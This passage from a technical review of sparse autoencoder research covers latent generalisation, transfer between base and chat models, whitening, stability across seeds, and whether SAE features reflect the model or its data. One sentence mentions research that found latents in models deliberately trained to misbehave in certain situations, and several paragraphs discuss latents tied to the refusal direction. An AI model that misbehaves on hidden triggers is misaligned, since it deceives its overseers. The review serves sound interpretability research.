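Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether latents keep their meaning on text that was not used to find them. They studied answerability, meaning whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They searched Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents for single latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages. They then tested the best latents on other questions, including equations with an undefined variable and questions about the age of a celebrity or an unknown person.

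On the original questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. On new datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. In the later of the two layers studied, several latents and the probe did well on equations. Some latents matched the probe on a second set of passages, but those latents did badly on yes-or-no questions, and the probe did badly on celebrities. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single latent on the new datasets.

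Yet the earlier layer had good latents for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities. The search missed them because other latents worked better on the original passages. One explanation is splitting. "The passage does not say" and "this variable has no value" occur in different contexts, so an SAE might reduce its activity by giving them separate latents. Heindrich and colleagues suspect both splitting and the training objective. But the linear probe, which does not use an SAE, also failed on some datasets, so the model may have no single variable for answerability. Their experiment varied the text used to select latents but not the SAE, so it cannot show whether broader training text would have produced a more general latent.

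### From a base model to a chat model

An SAE trained on one version of a model can also be applied to another version. The post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well on the chat versions, and suggests that the two versions' activations are very similar. But the SAEs did not transfer for the first version of Gemma 2B, or for the fewer than 1% of activations that were unusually large. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also concludes that transfer depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it.

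Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the text from that of the model. They trained TopK SAEs on web text with base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. Switching the test text from web pages to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Text again mattered more than the checkpoint, this time in larger models. For the Qwen models, unexplained variance changed little at either step, perhaps because their base versions had already trained on many conversations. If the same was true of the older Qwen model that Kissane and colleagues used, it would help explain why the checkpoint mattered so little in their study.

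Galichin and colleagues doubt that similar activations fully explain the transfer. They ran the same web text through the base and chat versions of each model and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17% of the total. The base SAE's error on the chat activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. Only 10 to 50% of the latents active on either activation were active on both. With 100 active latents per activation, that is 18 to 67 shared latents. They call this feature drift, by which they mean that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

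The error ratio is less informative than it seems, because an SAE can score low on it just by working normally. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine below 0.9, their squared distance is more than a fifth of their squared length. An SAE with an error of a tenth of the squared length would therefore have a ratio below 0.5 on every selected token. The low overlap also needs a baseline, since two base-model activations equally far apart might share no more latents.

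In a stronger test, Galichin and colleagues used the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents in the base SAE that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, separately for the chat model and the base model. The best combination of decoder directions from 64 latents chosen using the chat model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for those chosen using the base model's. Only five latents were in both sets. Harmful instructions therefore activate different latents of the base SAE in the chat model than in the base model.

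But a cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. The 26% explained is far above chance, since 64 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would explain only about 3%, but the unexplained part could still include something new in the chat model. An SAE trained only on the base model cannot learn an atom for a new feature, so it cannot rule out new features. The unexplained part could also be an old feature that web text rarely activates, as in the experiment by Kissane and colleagues. Feature drift plausibly explains why the SAEs transfer, but this evidence does not establish that fine-tuning adds few features.

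Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a design better suited to separating the two causes. Researchers start with an SAE for the original model, then fine-tune that SAE either on new text or on the activations of the fine-tuned model. Every version starts from the same dictionary, so they can follow a latent from one version to the next without matching SAEs trained from different random starts. They used this method on models deliberately trained to misbehave in certain situations and found latents associated with that behaviour.

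### Whitening the activations

Researchers can also keep the text and model fixed and change an SAE's training data by rescaling the activations. Whitening removes the correlations between directions and gives every direction the same variance. Under efficient coding theory, whitening helps because correlated signals partly repeat each other, so sending them separately wastes capacity. Many neuroscientists believe the retina does something similar, and Olshausen and Field whitened their photographs before learning a sparse code. SAE training usually omits this step.

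If μ is the mean activation, E the matrix of principal directions and D the diagonal matrix of their variances, the whitened activation is

x_w = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

The researchers have to estimate μ, E and D from activations, so the transformation itself depends on the text.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, first illustrated the benefit of whitening in two dimensions. They mixed two sparse sources and compared every possible pair of dictionary directions. The pair that gave the sparsest codes often failed to recover the sources from the original data, but it did recover them after whitening. ICA begins with whitening for the same reason. Whitening makes the directions of independent sources with equal variance perpendicular, so only a rotation remains to be found. This argument does not fully apply to SAEs, because they have more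 dictionary directions than input dimensions and concepts in text are often correlated.

They then trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with and without whitening, and scored the SAEs with *SAEBench*, including its test of how well a single latent classifies text.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.3% | 75.7% |
| ReLU, whitened | 77.2% | 81.2% |
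| TopK | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| TopK, whitened | 79.4% | 80.9% |

Whitening made reconstruction worse and classification better in both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Two other scores, which measure how removing latents affects classifiers, rose by 54% and 372% for ReLU SAEs but did not change significantly for TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt attribute this difference to the flexibility of soft sparsity. It may instead arise because whitening changes the scale of the activities, so the same L1 penalty may produce a different L0, whereas TopK keeps L0 fixed. In tests on artificial data, Chanin also found these two scores unreliable and sparse probing better, so the gain in classification is the more convincing result.

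The reason for the gain is unclear. Sarawatula and Klindt say that whitening gives all directions equal importance, but their method converts the reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error, so directions with high variance still dominate the error. The sparsity penalty, however, applies to the whitened activities. For a single latent along a direction with standard deviation s, the penalty lowers the best activity by λ/(2s²) standard deviations with whitening and by λ/(2s) without. If λ = 1 and s = 0.5, the reduction is 2 standard deviations with whitening and 1 without. Whitening would then make weak directions harder to represent in a ReLU SAE, so the gain may come from easier optimisation.

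Whatever the cause, the result shows that an SAE's latents depend on the scale of the activations as well as on the text. Rescaling the SAE's input affects how well a single latent can represent a concept, even though the language model is unchanged.

### The comparison with rearing experiments

Experiments that swap an SAE's training text resemble those in which researchers raised kittens in striped cylinders or with one eye covered. In both, researchers change the input, keep the rest as constant as they can, and look for changes in the code. The SAE's closest counterpart is the kitten's cortex, since both adapt to their input.

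Changing the training text of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the language model unchanged. This is more like showing an adult cat a different film and fitting a new description to the same cells' responses than like rearing a kitten among vertical stripes. The rearing changes the kitten's brain, and the physiologist then records from cells that the animal uses to see. To find out how training text shapes a language model's own features, researchers would have to train models on different text and compare them on the same test text.

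Within this limit, swapping the text gives clear evidence about the SAE, because when the model and training settings are the same, any difference larger than random seeds produce must come from the text. The experiments can also show that a dictionary is incomplete. Kissane and colleagues computed, without an SAE, a direction along which the chat model distinguished harmful from harmless instructions. The SAE trained on web text had no latent close to that direction. The absence of a latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the corresponding variable.

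A latent that appears only after the training text changes is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the variation the latent describes. A latent's usefulness to people does not show that the model uses it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a classifier or search tool built on SAE latents can work well without revealing what the original model computes. A medical SAE may thus be the best tool for studying medical text even if the model does not divide medicine up the same way.

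## Repeated training with new random seeds or less data

A number called the seed sets an SAE's random starting weights. If the training data fully determined the dictionary, two SAEs that differed only in their seed would learn the same latents, apart from their order. The fifth prediction from image coding was the weaker claim that changing the data should alter the dictionary more than changing the algorithm does. To test either claim, researchers need to know how much two SAEs trained on the same data differ.

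### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers usually count two latents as a match if the cosine between their atoms is at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Matched atoms can still differ considerably, since at a cosine of 0.7 only half of one atom's squared length lies along the other.

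Suppose that SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these invented cosines between their atoms.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, at cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.80. Both reach the threshold, so two of the three latents in A match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.90, and only A1 reaches the threshold.

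Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the atoms and once on the encoder weights, and count a latent as shared only if both runs match it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Nearest-neighbour matching gave them almost the same share of shared latents, because few latents have the same nearest neighbour.

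### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

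Some of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description was 87% accurate at identifying which passages activated it. Its best match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and responded to characters inside longer words. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another run would learn the same latent.

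Earlier results were more encouraging. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reported that their training runs were robust to changing the seed, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. Those studies used smaller ReLU SAEs. In their own tests, Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as width or the number of active latents grew, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

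In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed, and measured how often each latent recurred. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a matching atom. They call a latent stable if this rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The average rate was about 75%, but most latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

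They also compared types of SAE. The rows below pair SAEs that explain nearly the same share of the variance, because ReLU SAEs usually reconstruct less accurately than TopK SAEs at the same L0.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
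| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The ReLU SAE's features vary less across seeds than the TopK SAE's even when the two reconstruct almost equally well, so the ReLU SAE's worse reconstruction at a given L0 does not explain its stability. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local minima of the loss. They suggest that TopK makes the problem worse because a tiny change in the input can abruptly switch a latent on or off.

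L0 can greatly affect how many latents recur. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. With 64 active latents, 64% of all latents recurred in each of three runs, compared with only 3% with 256 active latents. Most latents in the second case hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the rest recurred. A code is barely sparse when the number of active latents can be up to half the number of dimensions, so many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the activations well.

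### When two latents count as the same feature

Matching latents by their atoms ignores when they fire. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare three kinds of similarity between latents: the directions of their atoms, their activity across a text, and the change in the model's output when each is removed. They prove that two latents can have identical atoms and never fire together, or perpendicular atoms and always fire together, even in SAEs that reconstruct their inputs exactly.

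They also allow partial matches. Each latent gets a weight proportional to its average squared activity, and optimal transport then assigns the weight of one dictionary to the other, preferring latents that fire together. In two 64-latent SAEs for a tiny model of children's stories, 99% of one latent's weight went to a single partner in the other SAE but made up only 55% of the partner's weight, a difference that a yes-or-no rule would hide. Both latents responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". In this model, the match between dictionaries also depended on the text used for the comparison, and was slightly better on stories about animals than on stories about families. The team found no clear difference of this kind in three larger models.

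*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared the effects of removing matched latents in two image models. Li removed a latent from one layer, separately removed its match from another run, and measured how each removal changed the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

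These SAEs used an L1 penalty and had up to 552 active latents per input, so the figures may not apply to sparser SAEs for language models. In Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that stable latents and their matches fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. Similar atoms therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to similar activity for latents that recur in every run. Li's results show that similar atoms are a poorer guide to the effects of editing the model.

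### Noise or a free choice of basis

A latent that fails to recur could be noise, reflecting little more than its random starting weights. Alternatively, the activations could contain real structure that several sets of atoms describe equally well. Training could then arrive at any of these sets as the SAE's basis for that part of the space.

In the earlier example, three evenly spaced atoms can reconstruct a circle exactly. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all three atoms by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged. If one run ends up rotated by 60 degrees relative to another, the highest cosine between their atoms is 0.5, so no latents match. Yet the atoms from both runs lie in the same plane, which would be unlikely if they were noise, and each run can reconstruct every point in that plane.

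Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared spaces of this kind by finding the main directions spanned by the unstable atoms in one run and measuring how well those directions described the unstable atoms in another. The directions described the second run's unstable atoms nearly as well as the first's. The unstable atoms also had a lower effective dimension than the stable ones, at 59 to 65% of the full space compared with about 80%.

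An artificial example showed that a free choice of basis is enough to produce this pattern. The team placed 80 features in generic directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example because a space with about 60% of the available dimensions is much less restrictive than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some latents may be unstable for other reasons. They also found that unstable latents matter less individually. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their lower firing rate, did less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

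Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, which should hold if a free choice of basis were common wherever atoms lie close together. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one had closer neighbours about 82% of the time but fired more often only 61% of the time. Perhaps many crowded regions contain separate but related concepts, such as the days of the week. Close directions leave the choice of atoms open only if the activations also fill the space between them.

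### When the data determine one dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that under suitable conditions, any sparse method that reconstructs the data recovers the same dictionary. This is the strongest version of the idea that the result depends on the data and not the algorithm.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extend the result to noisy data. In its simplest form, their theorem requires that no vector has two different codes with k active atoms. The artificial plane with 20 features violates this condition, because many different pairs of features can produce the same vector. The data must also contain enough different codes. For a dictionary of m atoms, a sufficient number of samples is

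N = m(k − 1) × (number of ways to choose k atoms from m) + m

This is 12 samples for three atoms and k = 2, but more than 10¹⁸⁰ for 16,384 atoms and k = 64. Far fewer samples may be enough, so this guarantee doesn't help decide whether an actual SAE has seen enough data.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, consider one SAE trained on a full set of activations and another trained on a fixed fraction of them, chosen at random. They prove that the two dictionaries become identical, up to the order of their latents, as the amount of data grows, under four assumptions:

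1. Both SAEs have the same design and loss, and give each kind of input the same weight.
2. With enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible inputs, for every setting of the SAE's weights.
3. Training comes ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
4. All dictionaries that minimise the loss over all possible inputs have the same encoder directions and atoms, up to one common reordering, and any clearly different dictionary has a higher loss.

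The first two assumptions ensure that both SAEs minimise nearly the same function. The third brings both close to its minimum, and the fourth ensures that there is only one minimum.

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds have the same loss function, so sampling cannot explain why they disagree. Either training gets stuck in different local minima, which violates the third assumption, or the loss has more than one global minimum, which leaves the choice of basis free and violates the fourth.

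Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, provide evidence of training failure. They trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known dictionaries. The atoms of a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.98 with their true counterparts when the dictionary had 3,072 atoms, but only 0.18 when it had 12,288. Their own method replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, as in the original sparse coding. It recovered the true atoms almost perfectly at both sizes, so the data were sufficient to determine the larger dictionary and the TopK SAE had failed to find it.

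On activations from image and language models, their method increased agreement between seeds by 18% for atoms and 36% for activities, compared with the average for six types of SAE. Some of the variation between seeds therefore comes from how SAEs are trained. The method also penalises similar atoms that fire together, so the gain may not come entirely from the better encoder.

In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The remaining instability could come from a free choice of basis or from local minima that more data does not remove.

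### Training on less data

Training-set size did not affect orientation selectivity in the image models of Hunt and colleagues, but its effect on SAEs depends on the measure used. Ghosh and colleagues ran web text through Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3 8B, and trained four types of SAE (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on 1%, 5%, 10% or all of each model's activations (5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens). They matched the latents of each SAE trained on less data to those of the 500-million-token SAE, using the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose.

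| Model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction quality approached the reference's much sooner. For the Gemma BatchTopK SAEs, fidelity to the model's output was only 0.007 below the reference at 5 million tokens and 0.002 below it at 50 million. Accuracy at classifying texts with a single latent did not differ significantly. So an SAE can reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference while sharing very few of its latents.

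However, small differences in fidelity can correspond to larger relative differences in error. In one pair of BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen, fidelity was 0.984 at 5 million tokens and 0.989 at 500 million. The smaller run therefore lost 1.6% of the original performance, nearly 50% more than the 1.1% lost by the larger run.

More data did not improve every score. The Gemma ReLU SAEs trained on 500 million tokens had absorption rates about 10 percentage points higher than those trained on 5 million, as we would expect if absorption lowers the loss.

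At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents, although only 2% passed the strict test. Ghosh and colleagues take this to mean that recognisable counterparts emerge before their directions agree closely. But one such pair, from the ReLU SAEs, matched a latent for medical topics in the smaller run with one for mathematics and code in the larger run. In two of their three example pairs, both latents have the same index number, which would rarely happen by chance. The runs probably started from the same weights, so some of the agreement may be left over from initialization.

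The effect of less data is also hard to separate from that of shorter training. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the smaller runs did take fewer steps, their latents may have had less time to converge. A second 500-million-token SAE with a new seed would have shown how much agreement to expect when neither run is short of data.

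### Choosing which activations to keep

Ghosh and colleagues also compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling covers the space more evenly but over-represents unusual activations. For Gemma at 5 million tokens, the activations it selected were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream. At 50 million tokens they were still 19% longer, whereas random selection left the average length unchanged.

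Random selection gave better reconstruction at the same budget, but farthest-point sampling gave higher AutoInterp scores in 79% of comparisons. Some of this gain may come from sparser activity. In one comparison of BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen, L0 on the test text was 63 with farthest-point sampling and 86 with random selection.

Efficient coding predicts such a trade-off, since an SAE trained on unusual activations fits a different distribution from the one researchers test it on. Farthest-point sampling also violates the first assumption of the theorem, because it changes how much weight each kind of input gets. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, it could produce a different dictionary than random selection would.

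### Comparisons with one SAE per training text

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, the earlier comparison of corpora on GPT-2 small, found that SAEs with different seeds agreed more closely than SAEs trained on different corpora. The SAEs for the Pile and RedPajama started from the same seed, so a change of seed cannot explain their low agreement. The fifth prediction therefore holds as a comparison between changing the seed and changing the corpus, although the data alone clearly does not determine the dictionary.

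Agreement between seeds depends on the width of the SAEs. In the same study, it rose from about 55% to between 71% and 83% when the SAEs had 3,072 latents instead of 12,288. A comparison of corpora therefore needs a seed baseline from SAEs of the same width. The missing control is to train SAEs on different documents from one corpus. Braun and colleagues came close to this, because their seeds changed the sampled text as well as the starting weights. Their runs remained similar, which suggests that new documents matter little, at least for small ReLU SAEs.

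Conclusions about single latents need the most caution. If a latent reappears in 75% of runs on the original text, it would be missing from one new SAE in four even if changing the text had no effect. Its absence from a single SAE trained on other text is therefore weak evidence that the text matters. Its absence from five such SAEs with different seeds would be much stronger evidence, since the probability of that happening by chance is about 0.1%. Researchers would first have to train several SAEs on the original text to establish that the latent usually recurs.

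Reconstruction varies much less between seeds. Across five runs on one layer of an image model, Li found that the unexplained variance ranged only from 10.4% to 10.5%. When Kissane and colleagues swapped chat and web text, explained variance changed by about 6 percentage points, so their conclusion about reconstruction probably holds even though they trained only one SAE per combination. The difference they found in latents for harmful requests was also large, but another seed might have divided that direction among the latents differently.

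Training several SAEs does not remove errors that lower the loss, such as absorption and hedging, so SAEs trained with many different seeds could learn the same mixed atoms.

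## Do the features belong to the model or to the data?

A latent that recurs in every training run does not come from the random starting weights. It could correspond to a variable the model computes with, or to a regularity in the text that appears in the activations but that the model doesn't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation, as SAEs do, are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model.

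Features of the activations explain a layer's statistics, for example by letting us describe its activations in few bits, whereas features of the model make its computation simple. We can draw that computation as a graph, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another. The model's features are the ones that give this graph few edges and clearly separate parts. An SAE's loss rewards only short descriptions of the activations, so its latents are features of the model only to the extent that the two sets of features match.

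### Three premises

The sceptical argument rests on three premises:

1. An SAE trains only on the activations of one layer, and its loss does not depend on the later layers that read them.
2. The dictionary that minimises the loss depends on how the activations are distributed.
3. Activations carry structure from the input that the model does not use.

If all three hold, an SAE can devote latents to structure that plays no part in the model's computation.

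An ordinary SAE's loss depends on the model's activations but not on how later layers use them. Suppose two networks have identical layers up to the one we study and different layers after it. They produce the same activations on the same text, so SAE training gives both the same dictionary, even if their later layers use different variables. In a real network, however, training adjusts the early layers to suit the later ones, so the activations contain some evidence of how the model uses them.

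The example of French contracts showed that features depend on the data distribution. Dorrell's tests on GPT-2 showed that relations between latents can be acceptable on English web pages but violate the conditions for an optimum on French text.

The Apollo post illustrates the claim about unused structure with a hypothetical network whose two inputs, x and y, always fall on a complicated curve. The network treats the inputs as unrelated and never uses the curve, but anyone who decomposes its activations will find it. Text contains far more regularities than a finite model can learn, and activations are functions of text, so some of the unlearned regularities should appear in them, though nobody knows how many. A language model may have fewer of these than most networks, because almost any regularity in text helps predict the next token, so training favors learning it.

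The post also cites the finding that SAE latents depend heavily on the SAE's training text. The model's variables stay the same whatever that text is, so a dictionary that changes with the text cannot be a complete list of them. But two different dictionaries could each contain part of a much longer list, since the model uses different variables on different texts. Dependence on the text is therefore evidence that dictionaries are incomplete, but only weak evidence that their latents don't correspond to the model's variables.

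### The giraffe

Even when the model does use the information, an SAE can go wrong by dividing it into different units from the model's. In a thought experiment from an online discussion of SAEs, a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers that describe traits such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from those numbers alone. Someone trains an SAE on the later layers, using requests for many more than fifty animals.

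The SAE would probably learn a latent for "giraffe", another for "elephant" and so on, because one active latent then replaces up to fifty. A wider SAE might add "fat giraffe". Yet the later layers have no variable for giraffes. If we set the fifty numbers to fit a unicorn, the network draws a unicorn, even if there were none in its training data. A researcher who mistook the animal latents for the network's variables would conclude that it stores a compressed list of animals, and would miss the more general method it uses.

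A reply in the same discussion was that language models do many different things, but only a few on any one input. The 50 attributes would be inactive on most text, so they would be sparse after all. An SAE with a limited number of latents might learn the 50 attributes instead of the 1,000 animals because that leaves 950 latents to represent other things.

This reply works better for narrow SAEs than for wide ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1% of inputs concern animals, all fifty attributes are active on those inputs, and each animal always has the same attributes. Let the penalty for an active latent be a tenth of the error from leaving out a concept of strength 1. Replacing the attribute latents with one latent per animal means 49 fewer active latents on 1% of inputs. This lowers the average loss by 0.049, or about 0.00005 for each of the 950 extra latents. Using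 a latent for a new concept instead lowers the loss by 0.9 times the concept's frequency, which is a larger reduction only if the concept occurs more than about once in 17,000 inputs. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, concepts with a frequency of about one in 12 million had an even chance of having a latent, so an SAE of that size would lower its loss more by giving each animal its own latent.

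Sometimes the combined latents need no extra width. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the combinations took nine latents instead of six. With two colours and two shapes, the separate and combined dictionaries each need four. Both reconstruct the data exactly, so the combined dictionary, which is sparser, has the lower loss however strong the penalty is.

The Apollo post adds that the combinations also have the shorter description in bits, but this depends on the code. With four equally common objects, a code that uses the fact that each object has one colour and one shape needs two bits, whether the dictionary lists combinations or lists colours and shapes separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, the separate dictionary has 20 atoms instead of 100, so a measure that includes the size of the dictionary would favour the separate one.

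In the comments on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader made the related point that one could see from the activations alone that the space splits into colour and shape. The respondent answered that such a split could be present without the model using it, but agreed that the post's argument is suggestive but not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

### Resolution in the wrong places

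A model and an SAE can also divide a continuous range differently. The post describes activations that lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, each for a short segment, while the model uses only 100 directions, spaced more widely than the latents over most of the curve but more closely over a few crucial stretches. Efficient coding predicts such a mismatch, because an SAE concentrates its latents where inputs are common, while a model needs accuracy where mistakes would seriously harm its performance.

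Apollo's researchers found a dictionary of this type in GPT-2 small. SAEs trained on the input to its first layer learned a set of latents for successive segments of the curve that encodes a token's position in the text. This supports the prediction that many similar latents cover anything continuous. But no layer has acted on this input yet, so the result shows how position is encoded when it enters GPT-2, not how GPT-2 uses it.

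Computation can also create structure that the model doesn't use. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², and the next weights use only the one weighted sum of them that gives the answer. The other nine directions in the neurons' activation space have no effect, but the activations alone don't show this. The post scales this up to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, so each neuron helps compute 20 of them on average. An SAE would find many directions within each function's small subspace. These would look interpretable because they seem related to the right task, but almost none would match the direction the model uses.

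### The case for a match

The argument on the other side starts from the observation that representations are often additive. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image model a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the third. Across ten such examples, the match was well above a baseline for the activations, but not for the raw pixels.

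To explain this, they assume that hidden variables z, such as which objects are present, generate the data as x = g(z), and that a network turns the data into activations y = f(x). They cite a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues that if a network is trained to classify, the data meet certain conditions, and training reaches the lowest possible loss, then f(g(z)) is a linear function of z. This means the network undoes the complicated process that generated the data and represents each hidden variable as a direction in the activations. Predicting the next token is also a form of classification, so something similar might hold for language models.

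Compressed sensing then supplies the second step. If at most K of N variables are present at once, M dimensions are enough to recover them when M exceeds some multiple of

K log(N/K)

If 200 of a million variables are present at once, this comes to about 1,700, assuming the multiple is one and the logarithm is natural. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the numbers are at least plausible.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the two steps do not fit together exactly. The theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, whereas compressed sensing matters when there are many more variables than dimensions. They also accept that an SAE's simple encoder recovers the variables less well than the best possible method. A more basic difficulty is that the theorem requires every hidden variable to matter to the task, while the sceptics dispute whether activations also contain variables that don't.

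Even if both steps held, the recovered variables would be the ones that generated the data. In the drawing network, these might be the species or the fifty attributes, depending on how people came to make the requests. The theory therefore supports the claim that SAE latents can describe something real more than the claim that they are the units the model computes with.

Another reason to expect a match is that a network is itself an efficient code. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* treats each layer as a channel of limited capacity, so the network must learn to pass information forward economically. An SAE also learns an economical code, so the two codes might agree if the SAE's training data resemble the network's. The paper recommends using such data to measure superposition. Even then, distortion would be defined differently for the two codes.

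One of the paper's experiments shows that what an SAE finds can depend on the model when the data stay fixed. It measures how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the latents. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activity, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 100 when a hundred latents are equally active, and near 1 when a single latent dominates. The paper tracked F in a small network learning to add numbers modulo 53. F fell sharply when the network stopped memorising and began to answer new problems correctly. The arithmetic did not change, so the drop must reflect the change in the network.

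However, F is only a count, and it also depends on the SAE's settings. In networks trained on another artificial task, F levelled off as the SAE grew wider when the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or more, but kept growing when it was 0.01. The effective number of features is therefore more reliable for comparing networks with the same SAE settings than for estimating how many features a network has.

### SAEs for networks that have learned nothing

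Researchers can estimate how much comes from the data by training an SAE on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned no variables, so any structure in its activations comes from the text and the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

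- the trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a copy randomised in the same way, except for the trained vectors that stand for each token
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs

For each version they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens. They then used the "fuzzing" form of AutoInterp, in which a language model described 100 latents per SAE and judged from each description whether the right tokens were marked in a text.

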